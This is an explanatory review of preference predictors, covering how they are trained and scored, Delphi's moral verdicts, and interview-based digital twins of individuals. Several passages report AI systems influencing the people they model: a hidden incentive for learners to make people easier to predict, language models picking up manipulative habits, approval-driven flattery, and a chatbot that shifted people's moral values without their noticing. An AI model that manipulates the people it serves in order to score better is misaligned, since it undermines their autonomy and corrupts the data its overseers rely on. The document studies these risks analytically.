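# Preference predictors trained on human answers to value questions: how they work and how they can mislead the person they model

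## How a preference predictor is built, and how its output can reach the person

A preference predictor is a model that estimates what a person would choose, approve of or call right. Developers build one by fitting a model to judgements the person has already made, so that it can estimate those they have not made yet. Survey researchers use such models to estimate answers that would cost too much to collect. Film and music services use them to decide what to recommend, and AI companies use them as reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during its training.

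In many of these uses, the person also learns the prediction. Someone who hears that a model expects them to oppose a new road may think about the road differently, and then the model has changed the answer it was supposed to estimate. Some training methods give a better score to a model that does this. Whether a system has this problem depends on where its data come from and how it is scored.

### The parts and the training

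The modelled person is the human whose answers the model predicts. A value question is about what is good, right or preferable, such as "Should this patient get the kidney?", rather than about a fact, such as the patient's age. A log stores the person's answers as $N$ pairs $(x_i, a_i)$, each containing a question and the person's answer. For any question $x$, the model returns a probability $p_\theta(a \mid x)$ for every possible answer $a$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable numbers.

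*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) describes a simple version of this for the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs. The researchers replace the part of a language model that picks the next word with one that gives a probability to each permitted answer, such as each point on a scale from 1 to 10.

Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the log loss, or cross-entropy, as small as possible:

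$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(a_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each recorded answer, averaged over all the answers. An answer to which the model gave 80% has a loss of 0.22, compared with 1.61 for one to which it gave 20%. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

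Suppose a person says yes to a question 70% of the times they are asked it. A model that gives yes a probability of 70% has an average log loss of 0.61. At 90% the loss is 0.76, and at 99% it is 1.39. The loss is lowest at 70%, which is why training on log loss moves a model's probabilities towards the person's real frequencies. But even the best possible model has a loss of 0.61 on this person. If the person started saying yes 95% of the time, the best possible loss would drop to 0.20. So the loss can fall because the model got better or because the person became easier to predict, and the formula does not distinguish the two.

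The log can hold three kinds of data, the simplest of which is direct answers. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes further training Qwen3-14B, an openly available language model, on survey responses so that it gives a one-line prediction from a respondent's profile and a question. Much of this work pools many respondents, but *Aplaud* (2026) sets the narrower task of predicting one person's answers to unseen questions from their earlier answers.

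The second kind is pairwise choices, in which the person sees two options and picks one. The predicted probability may describe a group's choices rather than one person's. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the target is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to the other, so 70% means that about 70% of annotators are expected to prefer that response, not that any one annotator is 70% inclined toward it.

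The remaining kind is behaviour, which covers what people do without being asked their opinion. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. They computed the loss only on the text that recorded a human response, so the model wasn't trained to reproduce the instructions. On participants left out of training, its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the same language model without the extra training.

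In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that one formula can cover all of this. They treat each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$. The term $r$ is how much the person values what the option leads to, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options one unit of value apart, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time if $\beta$ is 3. Even switching off a robot counts as a choice, because the person could have left it running. But in such cases the researcher has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong estimate of what the person values.

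### Normalised accuracy

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants departed from their usual choice 10 to 18% of the time on average.

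To allow for people's inconsistency, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, divide the predictor's accuracy by the person's own consistency to get normalised accuracy. Suppose a person answers 100 questions twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer to 80 of them. If a predictor matches 68 of the original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85.

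The predictor got 68 answers right and 32 wrong, so its accuracy was 68%, not 85%. The person's wavering cannot explain all 32 errors. The person gave a steady answer to 80 questions and the predictor matched only 68 answers in all, so at least 12 of its errors, and possibly all 32, were on questions the person answered steadily.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. If a person has a 90% chance of saying yes each time they answer any question in a set, independently of their other answers, two of their answers to the same question agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicts yes agrees with them 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.10. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes the related point that, in essay marking, agreement between two human raters can understate the accuracy a model could reach, because each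 rater's score has its own noise.

### What a correct prediction establishes

High accuracy on new questions supports the claim that the model predicts what the person says. People often confuse this claim with two much stronger ones: that the model's predictions show what the person wants, and that what the person says is right.

Inferring what a person wants from their answers requires an assumption about how the person turns wants into answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* proves that this assumption cannot be learned from behaviour alone. For example, someone who always picks the best option by one standard behaves exactly like someone who always picks the worst option by the opposite standard. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, and preferring the simpler one does not settle which is true. Ruling out the second, which nobody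 believes about real people, requires an assumption about human reasoning that is not in the data.

The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a model built on choices can mistake an addiction for an authentic preference, and that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that preferences are the wrong target, because they leave out much of what people mean by their values. Even without accepting that argument, we can see that a model trained on a gambler's record of bets could be excellent at predicting bets but a poor guide to what the gambler hopes for.

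*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) lists reasons direct answers go wrong, including bias, missing knowledge and too little time to think. It proposes a different target, the answer the person would give without those limits. This answer is counterfactual, so no log contains it, and accuracy measured on a log cannot show that a model predicts it.

Whether what the person says is right is another question. The same essay separates actions that people consider good from actions that are objectively good, and notes that objective goodness is not available as a training target. This distinction is easy to lose once a system starts answering questions. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which presents a model called Delphi, describes the project as recording moral opinion without prescribing any. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that giving ethical judgements is itself a normative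 act. Both have a point, because the training data support only a statement about what people say, but a user who asks a question and reads "it's wrong" has been given a moral judgement.

### Four routes back to the person

**Someone shows the person the prediction.** Its effect seems to depend on whether it comes with reasoning. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI answers shifted participants' moral judgements when accompanied by reasoning, but had little effect on their own. Knowing that a prediction exists can also affect people's choices. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered people two boxes. One always held a dollar. The other held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so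 taking both always paid a dollar more. In the larger of two experiments, 42 to 45% of participants still left the sure dollar, although they had not seen the prediction, compared with 15% when they believed a random device had filled the box.

**Someone acts on the prediction.** A music service that expects a listener to like ballads plays ballads, which may lead the listener to like them. A prediction that comes true because someone announced it or acted on it is a self-fulfilling prediction. One that is correct given the effect of announcing it is a fixed point, and there may be several. Naito and Shirado also ran a five-round version in which participants learned the prediction after each round. The supposed AI predicted the same thing every time, so its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their choices. They interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but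 the payoffs may explain part of the rise. It occurred where the system always predicted that people would take both boxes, which left the second box empty, so anyone who took only that box got nothing and had good reason to switch.

**The model can shape the questions.** *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares asking "Do you prefer A or B?" with asking the same question in light of an argument, and predicts that different wordings will interact differently with people's biases. Some training methods choose the next question based on what the model has already learned. A system that chooses the questions and their wording can therefore change the answers without showing the person a prediction.

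**The model's suggestions can change the answers that get logged.** For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 people to mark the themes in quotations from community conversations. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when annotators worked unaided, and 81 to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions before answering. The model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, though the model had not changed. These were paid workers interpreting strangers' words, and people may be harder to sway about their own values. But a log that contains the model's suggestions, confirmed with a click, will still overstate the model's accuracy. It can also inflate the normalised score, because when a person accepts the same suggestion twice, the model looks accurate and the person looks consistent.

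A log can also change because the people contributing to it change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a recommender may drive some users away and that those who stay may be easier to predict.

### Influence and the incentive to influence

Influence is any change that the system's output causes in the modelled person's answers. The training objective creates an incentive to influence if the system would score better on it by changing those answers. Such an incentive does not imply that the system wants or plans to change them.

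Influence and the incentive to influence can each occur without the other. In the box experiment, people were influenced without any such incentive, because no algorithm was making predictions or being trained. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical case, in which a language model that imitates human writing picks up manipulative habits from the text without being rewarded for their effect on a reader. A system may also have an incentive to change people but never do so, because it has too little data or the effect is too hard to learn.

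Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score, hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were not there, and pursued if the learner engages in the behaviour. With a fixed log, the incentive is absent because the model's output cannot change answers already recorded. With online learning, it can be present because new answers keep arriving from people who have seen the model's output. If a person shifts from 70% yes to 95% yes, the loss falls from 0.61 to 0.20, whatever caused the shift.

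In the researchers' simplest test for hidden incentives, a model forecasts two random quantities, and the right forecast for both is zero. They added a loophole in which a forecast above 0.5 for one quantity makes the other less variable at the next step, which lowers later losses. Models trained in the ordinary way did not use the loophole. When the researchers added an outer loop that trains several copies side by side and periodically replaces the worst scorers with the best, the models often used the loophole, although the loss function was the same. The loss function alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a system will learn to exploit its effect on people.

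### Isolation

Isolation means that the system's output cannot affect the answers that define its target. The simplest example is a log that closes before the system produces any output. Some proposals would record a person before the AI exists.

Such a log fully closes the route through recording, since no later suggestion can enter it. It closes the route through questions only if someone other than the system chose and worded them. The other two routes, showing the prediction and acting on it, can still change the person's mind, but the change never reaches the answers that determine the system's score. Isolation in this sense removes the incentive to influence the person but leaves influence possible. Krueger and colleagues regard that as often the better outcome, since people should remain free to change their views when they meet a good argument. However, the log goes out of date as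 their views change.

A system can also seem isolated when it is not. A company might retrain its predictor every month on the previous month's answers. Each training run uses a fixed file, so no single run rewards the predictor for influencing people. But the answers in June's file come from people who spent May reading the predictor's output. If staff keep whichever version scores best in live use, their choice acts as the outer loop did in the forecasting test, and over enough months they may select a version that scores well because of how it influences its users.

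## Delphi, a model trained on crowd judgements of right and wrong

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral verdict, such as "it's rude" for ignoring a friend's phone call. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put it on a public website in October 2021, and visitors sent it more than four million queries. It is a preference predictor that models a crowd, unlike other researchers' simulations of single individuals.

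### The judgements and the model

The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* explains that the researchers assembled them from existing datasets, which crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) had labelled. Most of the examples come from the Social Chemistry dataset. Its makers took 104,000 everyday situations from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Crowdworkers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, for example that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. The other datasets cover short moral stories, clear-cut everyday cases and offensive social media posts.

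There are far fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements, because the researchers reused many of them. They presented each action from the moral stories in six forms, as a statement and as a question, with and without background, so the 144,000 examples from that source cover about 24,000 actions. The researchers also made 478,000 yes/no examples from the rules of thumb, partly by reversing them automatically. "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the correct answer.

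The researchers started from Unicorn, a version of Google's T5-11B language model with extra training on common-sense questions, and trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days. T5-11B has 11 billion adjustable numbers. Delphi handles two main forms of question. In the free-form version, a user describes a situation or asks about it, and Delphi returns one of three classes (good, up to the individual, or bad) and a short phrase. In the yes/no version, the user enters a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees, again with a short phrase.

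The researchers tested Delphi on examples they had kept out of training:

| Test | Delphi | Always choosing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form, three classes | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Free-form, bad versus the other two | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Yes/no | 98.0% | 50.0% |

About two-thirds of the errors in the first row disappear in the second, so most of them were confusions between "good" and "up to the individual".

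The best-known figure for Delphi's accuracy, 92.8%, comes from a different test, in which three crowdworkers voted on whether each of a sample of Delphi's phrases was plausible. The figure is the average of the free-form and yes/no results. The raters saw the verdict before judging it, which could have made them more likely to agree. There is no sign that it did, since automatic comparison with the stored labels gave even higher scores. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports 79.5% for GPT-4 when given no examples from the Norm Bank.

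### Whose verdict it is

Delphi predicts what its raters would say, and they were mostly educated white Americans. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, for which Delphi's output was "it's normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

The output also hides disagreement among the raters. Suppose 95% of them would call one action wrong and 55% would call another wrong. The website showed one verdict and no percentages, so a visitor could read "it's wrong" in both cases and not see that 45% of raters disagreed about the second. The training doesn't make this inevitable, because a model trained on log loss can learn how often people give each answer. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) accept that a good model could at best match a poll of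 the population that supplied its data.

To illustrate the danger, the critics cite discrimination against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe support. A model trained on pooled judgements from those places could reproduce the majority's view of Roma people.

Talat and colleagues also object that the verdicts mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi's output was "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, although one is a health question and the other a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues defend collecting a broad range of judgements by arguing that psychologists have found no clear line between moral norms and social conventions. That is a reasonable defence of including etiquette, but it does not cover medical advice.

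### How wording changes the verdict

Delphi's verdicts often changed when the relevant facts changed, as moral verdicts should. It output "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this ability, Delphi was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the better of two versions of GPT-3, an earlier language model.

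But Delphi's verdicts also changed with morally irrelevant details. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* lists several such errors. Delphi rated practising the drums okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. It rated torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but okay "if others don't see it", and genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". The paper suggests that phrases that usually accompany good actions can flip the verdict on a bad one. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* adds that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay, but spending $15 billion wasteful.

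The researchers also combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3% of them. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. They treat every disagreement as evidence of bias, but some may arise because a statement like the one about property can be read as a factual claim, which is false in some places.

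Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce such errors with a hybrid system that splits a situation into parts and checks Delphi's verdicts against each other and against rules such as "do not kill". Its accuracy was 3.7 points higher than Delphi's on difficult cases from the website, but 2 points lower on the Norm Bank.

Newer models have a similar weakness. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed language models' answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found their verdicts fairly stable under superficial changes to the text. The verdicts changed more when the researchers told the story from another point of view, and most when they changed how they asked for the verdict.

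### Does describing judgements become prescribing them?

The Delphi researchers aim to record moral opinion without prescribing any. They trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for common patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. Rawls later argued that general principles of justice must also correct those judgements, and the researchers agree.

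Talat and colleagues argue that a system like Delphi cannot avoid making moral prescriptions, whatever its developers intend. A survey finding that 70% of respondents disapprove of an action describes a population, but Delphi's answer "It's wrong" ranks the action as worse than its alternatives, as a moral prescription does.

They also argue that averaging is the wrong way to answer a moral question. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can be very accurate, but moral questions have no equivalent of the ox's real weight to check the average against. Views that were once widely held, such as the acceptance of slavery, changed because people argued against them. A model that turns today's common view into a verdict gives nobody a chance to argue back, and no particular person is responsible for what it outputs. They call such models "unsafe at any accuracy" because better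 prediction would not solve either problem.

In reply, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* compares Delphi to the World Values Survey, which publishes common moral opinions without endorsing them. The researchers say they do not make the further argument needed to go from "most people think this" to "everyone should do this". They also reject the charge that conflicting judgements make the data useless for ethics, arguing that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

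The second reply is convincing, but the first is weaker. The survey reports who was asked and how many agreed, while Delphi's output leaves both out. Adding them, as in "about 70% of US crowdworkers would call this wrong", would answer much of the complaint that the output is prescriptive. The output would still influence people, and the researchers note that people are more likely to think an action should be avoided if they believe most others avoid it. The website carried a warning against using its output as advice, and Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide. Experiments can test whether such a warning protects readers.

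### What happens when people read moral advice

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against. The researchers kept three of each and showed each participant one of the six before asking for the participant's own judgement.

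Each participant considered one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger into its path. Participants were told that the advice came from ChatGPT in half of the conditions and from a human moral advisor in the other half.

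The advice shifted judgements in both versions. In the bridge version, most people who read an argument for pushing the stranger approved of pushing, while most who read an argument against it did not. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference.

Participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar views without it. Yet the judgements that people said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, so although some participants were probably right, they could not all have been. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgement without the advice.

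The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source. They had announced this rule in advance, but it removed people after they had read the advice. If people who disagreed with the advice were more likely to forget it, the results would make the advice look more persuasive than it was.

Later experiments also find an effect, but their results differ on whether it depends on giving reasons, which matters for Delphi because its verdicts come without them. The AI-conformity study described earlier found that AI answers had little effect without reasoning. But *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants published in 2025, found that people accepted advice without reasons as readily as advice with them, whether it came from a chatbot or a human. It suggests that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that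 lets them escape it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday dilemmas and likewise found that advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. On balance, a verdict without reasons can probably influence people, at least when they find the question hard.

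The effect can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and four with a control chatbot. After the persuasive conversations, their ratings had moved 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations in the intended direction, and two weeks later the total shift was 1.0 to 2.1. The control conversations changed nothing, and participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. The exact sizes need confirmation, because the effects were very large, the sample was small, and the shift surprisingly grew after the conversations ended. Delphi, unlike this chatbot, was also not built to persuade.

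Other studies show limits. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice worked about as well as an expert's, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change. Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to act on an AI verdict if it fitted their existing beliefs and if they already viewed AI favourably. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with arguments they believed a human had written, but often could not tell which ones a human had actually written.

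### When readers' judgements become training data

The original Delphi modelled one group of people and influenced another. The crowdworkers gave their judgements before the model existed, and the visitors who read its verdicts did not contribute to the Norm Bank. Delphi could change a visitor's mind, but this could not improve its score. Recommenders that show people predictions of their own taste influence the same people they model.

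The researchers partly removed it when they trained an improved version, Delphi+. They showed annotators 78,131 queries from the website with Delphi's answers and asked them to correct any answer they thought wrong. At least three people reviewed each query, and the researchers preserved some of the disagreement by keeping their different answers. But the annotators had read Delphi's verdict before giving their own. If someone was unsure and left the verdict unchanged, it entered the training data as a human judgement.

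Suppose, for example, that 60% of annotators would call an action wrong without seeing the model's verdict, and 40% would call it okay. Suppose also that a quarter of those who disagree with the verdict switch to it when they see it. If the verdict is "it's wrong", 10 of the 40 switch, and 70% call the action wrong. If the verdict is "it's okay", 15 of the 60 switch, and 55% call it okay. The majority agrees with the model in both cases, so a model trained on the new labels would learn to repeat whichever verdict its predecessor gave.

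This can happen without any incentive to influence people. An incentive could arise, as with the monthly retraining described earlier, if developers repeated the process and kept the versions whose verdicts annotators corrected least. This problem is related to the flattery that appears in chatbots trained for approval.

The Norm Bank's labels were collected before anyone saw the model's output, so they provide a partial check on the new data. Delphi+ scored 80.2% on the three-class Norm Bank test and Delphi scored 80.4%, so the new data had barely changed how often the model agreed with the older judgements. But that result is weak evidence about the new queries, which the researchers chose because the Norm Bank covered their subjects poorly. To find out whether Delphi's verdicts had swayed the annotators, the researchers would have needed to show some of them the same queries without the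 verdicts.

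## Simulations of individual people built from interviews and surveys

Delphi gives the same verdict no matter who asks, so it cannot match the views of two people who disagree. Other researchers build a separate predictor for each person from that person's interviews and survey answers, and often call it a digital twin. Such a predictor can score well without capturing much about the person, because many people give the same answer to a typical survey question and a model can predict that common answer. A fair test therefore compares the predictor with models that have little or no information about the person.

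### From a two-hour interview to a prediction

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper is a revision of the study that introduced normalised accuracy, with a newer language model and several new comparisons.

Each participant first spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The script's 99 questions came from the American Voices Project, a large interview study of life in the United States. Participants began by telling the story of their lives, then answered questions about family, police, politics, health, religion and money. One program read the questions aloud and another transcribed the replies. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then either generated a follow-up question or moved on. The average interview included about 82 follow-ups, and the average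 participant spoke about 6,500 words.

Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The main simulations use the same general-purpose language model for every participant, without training it on the participants' data. The researchers put a person's transcript and up to four survey questions into the prompt and instruct the model to answer as that person would. Answering all the questions for one participant cost about $0.72, whereas the researchers paid each participant $30 for the second round.

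For comparison, the researchers built other simulations of the same people. One used only the person's age, race, gender, ideology and party, and another used a short paragraph the person had written about themselves. A third used the person's other survey answers, and a fourth combined those answers with the interview.

The simulations never received the person's survey answer to the question they were predicting. The researchers also dropped 27 GSS questions that were worded almost the same as interview questions, such as whether the person's mother had worked, and kept the other 150. If they had kept the 27, the interview simulation's accuracy would have been 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

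Both simulations still had some hints about the answers. The researchers had a language model read 200 of the interview transcripts, and it found that participants had stated their answers to about 10% of the remaining questions and implied their answers to another 31%. For questions about social and moral attitudes, the figures were only 1% and 23%, so the interview simulation mostly has to guess those answers from other things the person said. The survey simulation was given answers to related questions, such as a person's view of sex between teenagers when it predicted their view of sex before marriage. In an earlier test with GPT-4o on 100 participants, removing the whole block of related questions lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 60.2%.

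### Results for two generations of models

The first version of the study used GPT-4o, and the revision uses Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic. The table shows the percentage of the 150 GSS questions on which the simulation's answer exactly matched the person's.

| Information about the person | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic description | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Self-written paragraph | 56.2% | 59.7% |
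| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

Claude, the newer model, was more accurate by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points whatever information it was given. Its method was also simpler, since the GPT-4o version used additional notes that the model had written in the roles of a psychologist, an economist, a political scientist and a demographer. Using the interview instead of the demographic description improved accuracy by about the same amount with both models, 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 with Claude.

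Much of the interview was unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% with a bullet-point summary of the transcript, so the simulation relies very little on how people phrase their answers.

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' answers to the target questions and tested it on other participants. It reached 75.2% with the interview and survey answers in its prompt but 62.2% with only demographics, so training on other people's answers did not make up for missing information about the person.

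None of this improved predictions in the economic games, in which participants chose how much money to keep, share or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulation was off by 0.29 on average and the demographic one by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between the two rounds. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake. If so, a simulation that correctly predicts someone will call generosity important may still predict poorly how much they give.

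The accuracy figures also cover only people who returned for the second round. Another 415 people completed the interview but did not return, and the combined simulation matched only 68.3% of their answers. They were somewhat more religious and socially conservative than those who returned, and they did worse on questions testing whether they understood the games.

### Why a high score can say little about the person

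Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right 80% of the time, even though it captures none of the differences between them.

Now suppose a second model predicts no for 20 people, and 10 of them say no. It is wrong about the other 10 and misses 10 more people who say no, so it too is right 80% of the time. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two models. But the second model's predictions carry information about individuals, because half of the people it marks as no say no, compared with one in eight of the rest.

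One measure that can is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the average agreement after randomly shuffling the model's predictions among the people. Shuffling doesn't change the agreement for a model that predicts yes for everyone, so its kappa is 0. For the second model, $p_e$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so its kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38.

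The same problem affects the GSS results. A rule that predicts the sample's most common answer to each question for everyone is right 59.3% of the time. The demographic simulation with Claude beat that rule by about one percentage point, and the GPT-4o version did worse than the rule. The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the sample's own answers. But the most common answers in the 2022 GSS, which were publicly available beforehand, still matched 56.3% of participants' answers on the 132 questions that could be compared, while the demographic simulation with Claude matched 58.6%.

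Normalised accuracy, which divides a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency, has the same problem, because always predicting the most common answer still scores about 0.75 (59.3/79.5) without using any information about the individual. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that rule's 59.3% and the participants' own consistency of 79.5% a simulation closes. The demographic simulation closes about 5% of the gap, the interview simulation 50% and the combined simulation 67%.

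Park and colleagues tested whether the predictions were specific to each person by comparing them with a generic simulation that had no information about the person. In a sample of 200 participants, the demographic simulation matched the generic one on 75% of answers and the actual person on 61%. The combined simulation matched the generic one on 64% and the person on 73%. This is good evidence that the interview and survey answers make the predictions personal.

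They do so for moral questions too, though less completely. On 30 questions about social and moral attitudes, the demographic simulation matched 61% of answers and the combined simulation matched 69%. The improvement was larger after correcting for chance agreement, with kappa rising from 0.16 to 0.40. When participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, their agreement with their own earlier answers had a kappa of 0.62.

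### Twin-2K-500

Results from Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, are less favourable. The dataset holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) describes how researchers build each person's digital twin from most of their answers and test it on 88 held-out questions from 17 tasks. These tasks are mainly experiments on biases in judgement, plus a study of what people would pay for products, so they contain few value questions.

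The first twins built from this dataset were about 72% accurate, with a normalised accuracy of 0.88. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises a later test by Peng and colleagues of twins of this kind on 164 further outcomes. Accuracy was 74.8% with the person's full history, 74.6% with 14 demographic facts and 73.4% with no information about the person, so hundreds of answers added 1.4 percentage points. For a typical outcome, the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people was only 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

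Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found much the same with six language models. Average accuracy on the 17 tasks ranged from 68% to 72%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

The twins scored much higher when Zhang and Ma calculated the correlation across questions for each person. This correlation can be high even when a model can't tell people apart. If nearly everyone rates kindness above wealth, a model that gives everyone the same two ratings, with kindness higher, will follow each person's pattern. In Park and colleagues' personality results, the GPT-4o interview simulation had an average correlation of 0.77 across each person's five traits, but 0.48 across people on each trait.

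Zhang and Ma also found that the twins were often more rational than the people they modelled. In one vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, which psychologists interpret as a bias against causing harm by acting. With five of the models, 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins refused. This is a serious fault in a preference predictor, because the model seems to replace the person's judgement with what it treats as the correct answer.

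Rewriting a person's history improves predictions only slightly. Ye and colleagues had a model sort each history into the person's background, how they make decisions and what they value. In a test with 100 respondents, this was 1.2 to 1.3 points more accurate than using the raw history. Most of the gain came from the part about what the person values, and it appeared mainly in the pricing questions.

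These results probably differ from those of Park and colleagues more because of the questions than because of the interviews, since survey answers alone worked nearly as well as interviews on the GSS. Someone's account of their life, or their view on one public issue, is some evidence of their view on another, but it may be very little evidence of whether they will fall for a particular trick of wording.

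### Whom the simulations get wrong

A low average error can also hide large errors for unusual people. Suppose that on a personality scale from 1 to 5, 80 people score 3, 10 score 1 and 10 score 5. A model that predicts 3 for everyone has an average error of only 0.4, but its prediction is off by 2 points, half the length of the scale, for each of the 20 people who did not score 3.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's social media posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. Including the posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait, and their predictions for people at the extremes often stayed close to the centre. When given a person's actual trait scores, GPT-4 could produce fitting answers, most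 clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. At least for that model, then, part of the difficulty was inferring traits from posts.

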